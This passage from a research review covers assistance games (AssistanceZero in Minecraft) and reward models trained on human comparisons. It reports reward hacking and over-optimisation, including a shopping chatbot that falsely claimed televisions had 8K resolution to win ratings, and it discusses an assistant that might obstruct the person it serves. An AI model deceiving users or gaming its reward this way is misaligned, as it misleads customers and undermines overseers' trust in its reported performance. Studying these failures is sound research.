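E[R] = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢ(k) · [dᵢ(sᵢ, k) − dᵢ(s′ᵢ, k)]

The network outputs the values pᵢ(k) directly. If an empty location should hold stone with probability 0.8 and stay empty with probability 0.2, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

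The derivation fails when the value of one block depends on another. Suppose someone wants two window frames in the same wood, and oak and birch are equally likely. Each window then has a one-half probability of each wood. Multiplying these probabilities gives one quarter to each of the four combinations, including the two mismatched pairs that the person would never want. This doesn't matter if the reward is the number of correct blocks. But if the reward is 1 for a correct pair and 0 otherwise, putting oak in both windows has an expected reward of one half, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives one quarter.

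A planner that guards against the worst case, like the one that avoided lava, would also need to know how likely mistakes are to occur together. Suppose the assistant is about to place 20 blocks, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. It should expect one mistake on average, whether or not the mistakes are related. If they are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one. If the blocks are either all right or all wrong, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole wall is wrong.

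Dependence between blocks also matters for learning, and AssistanceZero's network can capture it in its weights and memory even though its output leaves it out. A program that stored the 11,000 numbers and updated each location by itself would not change its prediction for the second window after seeing oak in the first. AssistanceZero instead recomputes every probability from the whole history after every step, including the imagined steps in its search. If windows matched in the training houses, the network can learn to make oak nearly certain at the second window once the person has used it at the first. In the same small test, an assistant without a recurrent memory contributed nothing to the house.

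In its imagined steps, AssistanceZero scores the simulated person's actions using the belief after each step. Suppose the network gives glass a 10 per cent chance at some location, and the simulated person then places glass there. Under the earlier belief, this looks like a probable mistake worth −0.8. But the person knows the plan, so the action is strong evidence for glass, and the belief after it might be 95 per cent. AssistanceZero scores its own actions using the belief before the step, because it can't see θ and so its actions reveal nothing about θ. This gives the same average as using the later belief for both players, with less noise.

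The network only approximates Bayes' rule, so its average prediction may shift from one imagined step to the next. This could make the search overestimate or underestimate what it will learn.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. It does not predict the goal or plan ahead. PPO easily learned to build known houses. But when a version with recurrent memory had to help a simulated person build an unknown house, it contributed 0 per cent of the structure, and the person took 203 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

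The reward signal was too noisy for PPO. It depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and an action that was sensible given the evidence was still sometimes wrong. The clearest early pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Of 21 combinations of memory, altered rewards and extra training signals, the best built 7 per cent of the house and the worst set the person back by 14 per cent. Training PPO to predict the goal as a side task did not solve the problem. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions to 158, which suggests that the gain came from planning with the prediction and not just from making it.

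*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by an early contributor to this research, describes more success with PPO. In 2017 its author used PPO to train recurrent assistants for people who were still discovering their own preferences. Solvers that tracked an explicit belief scaled badly, while the recurrent networks tracked it implicitly. But those problems were small, with simulated people choosing repeatedly among a few options.

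The best PPO assistant depended on being rewarded only for its own actions. This makes the signal less noisy, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks and the person would place 60 of them. Under the shared reward, which AssistanceZero uses, the pair earns 100 whoever places the blocks. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks earns 40 by helping and up to 100 by keeping the person away from the site. Laidlaw and colleagues report no such obstruction, and the pair finished 74 per cent of the house with the best PPO assistant, compared with 71 per cent for the person alone. But a more capable optimiser might learn to obstruct the person.

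### Eight simulated builders

Training takes millions of steps, too many for real people, so the assistant needs a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight.

Two maximise the reward, one trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO version also receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, so its behaviour approximates the Boltzmann rule.

Three more models imitate recorded behaviour. The recordings cover 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. They built alone in nine games and had help in the other nine from an experienced player who could not see the plan. One model learned from the solo games, another from the assisted games and a third from all 18. Because there was so little data, training relied on extra techniques. One of these, randomly swapping the block types in each recorded state, made the third model's predictions much more accurate.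 The models base their predictions partly on earlier actions, although the formal definition of the game does not require a person's behaviour to depend on them. This lets one model represent builders of differing skill.

The remaining three combine imitation with search, using a method called piKL. The search looks for actions that earn reward, but it starts from the imitation model's probabilities and is penalized for straying from them. The Boltzmann rule makes a similar trade-off, except that it favors closeness to random choice among all the options instead of closeness to recorded human behavior. A single constant in piKL sets the balance between reward and imitation. The simulated builder worked faster than people at one setting and more slowly at another, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose a value in between that matched the human pace.

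The table shows how well each model predicted real people building alone (lower scores are better) and how much of a house it finished by itself.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 18% | 71% |
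| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The error is an average negative log-probability. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the best imitation model typically gave a person's actual next action a probability of about 15 per cent, AlphaZero 0.1 per cent, and PPO 0.0005 per cent. The imitation models predict single actions well, but their small errors accumulate, and they fall behind real builders. The piKL models are slightly less accurate but build at a human pace.

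Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated builders and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst, probably because these builders work so quickly and efficiently that an assistant trained with them never learns to interpret pauses, detours and mistakes. The piKL builders produced the best assistants, although the best imitation model predicted single actions better. Milli and Dragan similarly found that a more accurate model of human teachers' behaviour did not lead to better inference.

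This is strong evidence against training an assistant on near-perfect builders, but weaker evidence against the Boltzmann rule itself. The PPO builder only approximates the rule, and the study did not fit a β to the recorded players. The comparison also used simulated judges, and six of the eight were based on the same five people. No real person played with an assistant trained on a reward-maximising builder.

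### Results with simulated and real people

In their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL builder based on all 18 games to test AssistanceZero against two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI. The first, which resembles code completion, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the next building action without seeing the plan, and it acts when it is confident. The second started from this model and then learned to copy the expert human assistant in the recorded games, a method known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives averages over houses that none of the assistants had seen in training.

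| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Action prediction | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| SFT | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took 27 per cent fewer building actions. The small rise in completion is within the margin of error.

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this comparison because it trained for millions of steps with the true reward available, while the SFT assistant had only nine games by one expert to copy. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with more data. Laidlaw and colleagues did try 540 combinations of settings when tuning the SFT assistant. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would require people to judge single actions. More than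 half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

An earlier workshop version by Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method only with simulated people. The full paper adds a study with 16 participants. Each was given a different house from the test set, shown as a transparent blueprint. After a practice round, they built that house four times, once alone and once each with the SFT assistant, the AssistanceZero assistant and an expert human. The order varied between participants to balance out what they learned by repeating the house, and nobody told them what kind of assistant they had.

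Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extended 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these averages, so the ranking is fairly secure even with so few participants.

In videos published by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant digs inside a foundation after the person marks its outline. It also continues a roof that the person has begun, leaving them free to work elsewhere. In another clip, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant starts removing the others. Participants singled out this ability to learn from corrections.

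The person can make this correction without trying to teach the assistant. The piKL builder plans as if the other player will do nothing, so its search never considers what the assistant will learn from an action. A person working alone would also break a block that didn't belong. Because walls in the training houses tend to be level, one wrong block at the top is evidence that its neighbours are wrong too.

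### Which simplifications survived

AssistanceZero uses a point estimate of the reward only in a harmless way. The goal θ can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with an entry for each block type at each location. The network's 11,000 probabilities are then the mean of θ, and AssistanceZero uses this mean to score each imagined step. Because the reward is linear in the entries of θ, the score is the same as the average reward over the possible goals. Planning with a point estimate usually does harm because it ignores what the machine could learn later. AssistanceZero recomputes the estimate after each imagined human action, so its search can take future learning into account.

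The reward is therefore still linear, and the factored belief depends on that. Within the game, the list of features is complete, since every arrangement of the ten block types has its own θ. But it leaves out wishes that a grid can't express. For example, a person who builds for pleasure may want to place the best blocks themselves, but the reward is the same whoever places them.

The chosen human model replaces the Boltzmann rule with piKL's mixture of recorded habits and search. This requires data from people, though surprisingly little.

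This setup weakens the assumption of short horizons. The assistant plans through sequences of actions and estimates what follows, in games of up to 1,500 steps. But each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by 5 per cent. A correct block placed 20 steps from now counts for 36 per cent as much as one placed immediately, and one placed 100 steps from now for 0.6 per cent. The assistant therefore has almost no reason to give up reward now for information that will become useful hundreds of steps later.

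The sets of states, actions and goals are still finite, but they no longer need to be small. The network lists actions but never states or houses. Listing is feasible for 20,000 actions but not for every sentence an assistant could write.

The study makes other assumptions too. The designers supplied the form of the reward, so the assistant knew the person wanted a house and only had to infer which one. All the goals, including those in the test set, came from one collection of small houses, so the study doesn't show what the assistant would do for someone building a ship or a maze. The designers trained the goal prediction on the true θ of every simulated game, which they would not have for a real user. The simulated person stayed fixed throughout training, whereas real people may change how they build once they have an assistant. The participants also had a blueprint, so they knew their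 goal exactly and had no reason to change it.

### Safety claims in a world without an off switch

AssistanceZero tested whether assistance games can produce useful help at scale, but it did not test most of the framework's safety claims.

The experiments tested deference only partly. The assistant responded to corrections, and participants noticed, but the published results don't measure how often it accepted a correction or persisted in a mistake. It had no off switch and no command to obey. Mistakes were also easy to undo, which removes most of the reason to wait for a person. Suppose there is a 0.55 probability that an empty location should hold stone and a 0.45 probability that it should stay empty, and the person's next action will reveal which. Placing the stone correctly earns 1 now or 0.95 a step later, so waiting is worth 0.55 × 0.95, or 0.52. If the assistant places the stone at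 once and is wrong, it loses 1 and then earns 0.95 by breaking the block a step later, for a net loss of 0.05. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.53, slightly more than waiting, even though it will be wrong 45 per cent of the time. If nobody could break a misplaced block, acting at once would be worth only 0.10. An assistant trained where mistakes are this easy to undo gets little practice at waiting in situations where they are hard to undo.

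The person is also protected in Minecraft because errors are reversible. The person can break an incorrect block and carry on, whereas in the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, they have one move left before the robot completes the wrong shape.

The results are consistent with the claim that the machine converges on the right goal, because the assistant helped with houses it had never seen. But the paper measures how well the assistant helped with building, not how accurately it predicted the houses or whether blocks predicted with 90 per cent confidence were right 90 per cent of the time. The assistant could only move, place blocks and break them, so it could not ask questions. It could seek information only by choosing where to build and when to wait.

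The assistant had little opportunity to deceive, because both players could see the whole grid and the person also had the plan. The incentives to hide information that Emmons and colleagues identified arise only when the person cannot see everything. The study also never used the participants' ratings in training, so it could not show whether an assistant trained on approval would have learned to earn it dishonestly. The experiment therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the argument that a shared reward removes the motive to do so.

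### After AssistanceZero

The most direct successor is BlockAssist, a Minecraft assistant from the computing company Gensyn. *Introducing BlockAssist* says the assistant uses the same combination of prediction and search but keeps training on recordings of its user's games. This could relax the assumption of one fixed human model, though the announcement gives no measurements of whether the assistant improved. Gensyn has since moved the project to an archive of products it no longer actively maintains.

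Other researchers have returned to smaller worlds to study when an assistant should commit to a goal. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a person assemble two coloured blocks and has to generate its own guesses about the goal at every step. Waiting too long leaves it little to contribute, but it loses time if it commits early to the wrong blocks.

Most of the recent work replaces the grid of blocks with goals written in ordinary language. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the assumption that θ is fixed and comes from a known set. Someone planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. Their system keeps a changing list of such goals. A language model proposes new ones, removes those that no longer fit and compares the rest in pairs to estimate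 which are more likely. The system did better than assistants without an explicit list in simulated shopping, household and coding tasks. But the theory no longer applies, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AssistanceZero's solver cannot handle conversations or goals in natural language. The paper's assistant, REVOIR, keeps a small weighted list of guesses about what the user means. For each question it might ask, it simulates the possible answers and works out how much better its next action would be than if it acted immediately. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden on the user. One variant splits θ into parts and keeps separate beliefs about each, as AssistanceZero does with locations.

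REVOIR tests the claim about asking questions, which the Minecraft game could not do. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often calculated that a question would add nothing, much as a Minecraft assistant can risk misplacing a block because the mistake is easy to fix. Its calculation looks only one exchange ahead, so it again combines open-ended goals with a short horizon. The simulated users were language models too, although REVOIR used a different model to represent the user.

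In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model also proposes goals for a robot arm, such as cleaning a plate once the arm has picked up a sponge. The robot updates the probability of each goal from the person's joystick movements and revises the list as the scene changes. In tests with 12 people, this method reduced the time they spent steering. When a person's movements match none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to them. AssistanceZero has no equivalent, and because its probabilities at each location must add up to one, it has a prediction for every block even when the person is building something unlike any house in its training data.

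## Reward models trained on human comparisons

AssistanceZero can use a hand-written form for the reward because every house fits on a grid, but nobody can write down what makes a good answer to every question a user might ask a chatbot. Chatbot developers therefore have people compare answers, and train a second network to predict which answer a person will choose. This is reward inference on a much larger scale than in the robot and kitchen examples, and it keeps only some of their simplifications.

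### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies.
2. The model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and human raters pick the ones they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt x and a reply y and outputs one number, r(x, y).
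4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the model of step 1.

The reward model replaces the raters because step 4 needs scores for a huge number of new replies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that collecting human feedback on each reply in real time would be too expensive. The method works well enough that raters in a 2022 result cited there preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

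Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

P = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Developers don't need to choose another β, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose the reward model gives one reply a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32 and 1.49, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first reply with probability 3.32 ÷ 4.81, or 0.69. If the rater does, training raises the first score relative to the second, with an adjustment proportional to 0.31, the probability the model gave to the other choice. If the rater chooses the second reply, training adjusts the scores in the opposite direction, in proportion to 0.69. Over many comparisons,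 the network approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of rewards that makes the raters' choices most probable.

A reward model's predictions of which reply people will prefer depend only on differences in reward between replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to one prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant.

Step 4 maximises the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over replies, π, has moved from the initial one, π₀. The best solution is:

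π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) ÷ λ)

The Boltzmann form appears again, but here it describes the language model's behaviour rather than the human's. A small λ means strong optimisation. Developers can also skip reinforcement learning. They can have the language model write n replies and use the reward model to pick the best, or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

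### What changed and what stayed

Reward models trained on human comparisons learn their features instead of relying on a designer to choose them. The last layer usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, so the reward is still linear in the learned features. A missing feature, like the robot arm's "distance from the owner's lap", is less of a problem because the network can learn to represent almost anything in the text, but it can also learn features that raters never meant to reward.

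With comparisons, the sets of actions and states no longer need to be small. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a demonstration depends on a sum over everything the person could have done. For a reply of 100 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, that sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. The probability of a comparison depends only on the two replies being compared.

Training a reward model on human comparisons still involves three simplifications. The same noise rule is applied to every rater. Training usually produces a single reward function, which is a point estimate. The horizon is often one step, because raters judge a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the conversations compared in RLHF differ only in the assistant's last message.

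RLHF first learns a reward model and then acts on it. If a request is ambiguous, the reward model learns roughly how well each reply suits, on average, the people who might have sent it. Maximising that average is sensible if the conversation ends with that reply, but not if the user could answer a clarifying question.

### Optimising a fixed reward model too far

A reward model is most accurate on replies like those the raters saw. Training then moves the language model towards replies with unusually high scores, some of which are high because the reward model is wrong. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the consequences.

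Suppose a model gives one of three replies with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score for something like an authoritative tone. The spurious score is 1 for the rare third reply and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward model looks good. The table gives the best solution for several values of λ.

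| Strength of optimisation | Probability of the rare reply | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As a model is trained against a reward model, its reward keeps rising while its quality rises and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Leo Gao and colleagues documented this in 2023 by training models against one reward model and scoring them with a stronger "gold" one. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their curves, in which the gap between the two scores measures the over-optimisation.

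Newer kinds of reward have the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score being optimised climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

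Optimising a flawed reward doesn't always improve quality at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a flawed reward and tested it on 320 held-out examples. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 4, while the answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 33 per cent at step 45 of 476. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect reward need not reduce quality. If it overrates every reply by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the replies that optimisation can find.

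The KL penalty limits over-optimisation, but it also restrains good changes. Collecting new comparisons on the model's latest replies helps too, since it corrects the reward model where it has begun to fail. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

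If one reward function is unreliable, a designer can train several and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. On new comparisons of summaries from the same source as the training data, the 25 reward models of the largest size were about equally accurate, at 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different base models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal how much the human comparisons had left undetermined.

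Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members had different base models. Scores in the Bradley–Terry model include an arbitrary constant that can differ between members, so the scores needed a small correction before they could be combined. Models trained against the ensembles still exploited flaws that all the members shared. Summarization models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

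*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same in mathematics. With several evaluators instead of one, the reward rose more smoothly, but after long training it kept rising while true accuracy on school maths problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding members has limited value. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is:

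σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of reward models have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging just under two, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the models share.

Disagreement, by contrast, measures only the members' separate errors and misses the ones they share. If every member adds one point for a confident tone, their scores are the same as if confident replies really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires further assumptions or outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer. A second judge also helps, but its own mistakes make the ensemble look as if it had a shared error, so Afrin and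 Shihab recommend using two sources that fail in different ways.

A fully Bayesian reward model would assign a probability to every reward function that could explain the comparisons. Updating these probabilities exactly is infeasible for large networks, and ensembles are a rough substitute. Even exact updating would not remove a bias in the data. If raters favour long replies because they look thorough, and the Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as a noisy report of quality, more comparisons raise the probability of reward functions that favour length. The commuter's habit in the discussion of the Boltzmann rule is a smaller example of the same problem.

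### Penalties and questions

Designers usually turn uncertainty about a reward into a penalty. One method that Eisenstein and colleagues tested for combining an ensemble's scores subtracts their standard deviation from their mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when either the machine's value estimates or its human annotators disagree. In gridworlds and simulated walking robots, with three simulated annotators, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent. The method assumes that errors are larger where disagreement is larger, so it misses errors shared by all the estimates and annotators.

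A penalty makes a machine avoid uncertain options but does not by itself give it a reason to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a medical report and is equally likely to be a specialist or a beginner.

| Reply | Value to a specialist | Value to a beginner | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
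| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A chatbot that maximises the mean picks one of the first two replies and is wrong half the time. With the penalty, it chooses the compromise, which is worth 4. If it can ask the user which explanation they need, and asking subtracts 1, it gets 9.

The penalty depends only on how uncertain the chatbot is, while the value of asking depends on whether the answer would change what the chatbot does next. The robot in the off-switch game also waits for a person because the person's response could change what it does. Caution may be the best the chatbot can do if the user has gone offline and can't answer, but if the user is there, being cautious instead of asking means missing information that the chatbot could easily get.

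An ensemble is also unsuited to this purpose because developers use it during training, to represent uncertainty about what raters in general would prefer. The finished chatbot doesn't use it, so a user's objection to a reply doesn't update it. To defer as the theory intends, a chatbot needs a belief about what the current user wants that changes during the conversation. This belief can be explicit or implicit in what the network has learned.

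### Raters who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared reward. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer short replies, which are worth 1 to them, and 30 per cent prefer full replies, which are worth 5 to them. Each group's less preferred style is worth 0 to that group. If all raters follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the first group picks the short reply 73 per cent of the time and the second group 0.7 per cent of the time. Short replies win 51 per cent of comparisons in the pooled data, so the reward model gives them a slightly higher reward.

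Giving everyone short replies is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average, and giving everyone full replies is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the reward model scores the worse policy higher. How strongly a rater feels affects the data only through their error rate, and a rater who already chooses full replies 99 per cent of the time can hardly choose them more often. Asking each user which style they want is worth 2.2, minus the inconvenience of being asked.

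Singha's discount would lower the weight of the reward here because the annotators disagree. That is reasonable if the disagreement means nobody knows what is good, but in this example everyone knows what they want, and the data don't record which annotator wants what. An ensemble might not reveal the problem, since with enough comparisons all its members would learn the same 51 per cent.

An assistance game handles this case by making θ a property of the user. The distribution of preferences among raters then becomes the prior over θ, and the user's messages are the evidence.

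### Feedback given before the consequences

A rater who judges a reply immediately has to guess how useful it will turn out to be, and the reply itself can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three products on offer. True utility is −1 if the customer buys a product without the needed feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

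When feedback was given right after the chat, ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

The alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome before the rater compares the two chats. A language model simulates the customer's decision and what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks 8K. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot gain by misleading the language model, as long as that model predicts outcomes without relying on the chatbot's claims.

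Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chat, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chat again. They then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate is based on that choice.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
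| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. This is evidence, which the Minecraft study could not provide, that training on approval can teach an assistant to earn approval dishonestly. The setting was narrow, though, because a larger language model provided the ratings during training, and the participants read prepared replies and were assigned requirements.

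Hindsight feedback changes when the rater judges, but the method still relies on a rater and a reward model. It should help most with advice whose results appear soon. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

### Rewarding whole conversations

Judging replies one at a time also discourages questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete program that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other is a question about what the user needs. A judge scoring the immediate helpfulness of each reply prefers the program because it looks more finished.

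CollabLLM scores a reply by what follows it. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal g and continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average result:

reward of reply m = E[R(whole conversation; g)]

The reward R combines success at the task, a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and a penalty for how much the user had to read and write. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation. With this reward, the question scores much higher than the program.

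Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it with 201 people writing documents. People were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than with the original model and spent 10.4 per cent less time.

The training made the model ask for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent, and in 28 per cent of clear ones, up from 10 per cent. The best rate depends on how much being asked annoys the user, which varies. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) therefore trains an assistant that receives the penalty for asking as an input and adjusts how often it asks.

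Reasoning for longer does not replace this kind of training. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning models ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. The extra reasoning seemed to go mostly into improving the answer, and little into checking whether it was the one the user needed.

### Language-model training as an assistance game

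Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper with a proposal to replace RLHF with an assistance game played in conversation.

| Part of the game | In the proposal |
|---|---|
| State | all the messages so far |
| Actions | the next message from the user or the assistant |
| θ | a written description of a task, hidden from the assistant |
| Human model | a language model that plays a user with that task |
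| Reward | another language model judges at the end whether the task is done |

The assistant would be trained over many turns without knowing the task, so it would benefit from asking questions. Deception would be less rewarding, because the judge knows the task and may notice a failure that the simulated user missed. For programming, θ could be a set of tests the finished code must pass. If the user cannot see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice.

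Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with all these parts in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model summarise what each user was trying to achieve. They gave this summary to the simulated user and two judge models, but not to the assistant. Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns, and the judges scored it at the end.

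Only the simulated user varied between conditions. One was a standard language model told to act like a human user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the untrained assistant 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user 58 per cent of the time.

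A model role-playing a user is easier to help than a real user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that models trained as assistants write cooperative, well-organised messages when they play users, whereas real users say little and phrase requests confusingly. Suh and colleagues saw no benefit from using a larger role-playing model, but they did benefit from using a larger fine-tuned one. Similarly, the Minecraft study found that near-perfect simulated builders produced the worst assistants. In both settings, the model of the person therefore had to be based partly on recorded behaviour.

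In a separate test, the fine-tuned user gave its largest advantage, 12.9 points, in creative writing and no significant advantage in mathematics or programming. This fits the theory, since a maths problem usually states its goal, while a request for a story leaves most of it out.

These systems still optimise a fixed judge, so over-optimisation remains possible, which is why Suh and colleagues used different judges for their benchmark. A judge that reads only the conversation may also accept a false claim about a television, even if it is told that the customer wanted 8K. Hidden tests are safer because they check the result. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user itself, which improved results on a checklist of task requirements and needed less computation than an external judge. But this could bring back the incentive to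 please the user, unless the simulated user can tell whether the task was done.

Other researchers leave the language model's training unchanged and add the assistance game when the model is in use, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do with REVOIR. Ma and colleagues' test of their goal-tracking system shows that the hard part is generating the right hypothesis rather than choosing between hypotheses, which is the missing-feature problem in a new form. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the system always ranked a correct goal first if the list contained one. When it had to write the list itself, it was right 33 per cent of the time, no better than models that tracked no goals.

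### Checkable outcomes and written principles

Current training no longer relies on human comparisons alone. Where a program can check the result, developers often reward the model for a correct mathematical answer or for code that passes its tests. This removes the need to infer a reward from raters' noisy choices. It also removes the uncertainty about θ, because the task defines success. A model trained this way can become very good at solving stated problems without learning to find out which problem the user has. Laidlaw and colleagues' version for programming would use the same tests but hide the task from the assistant, which would have to learn both to identify the problem and to solve it.

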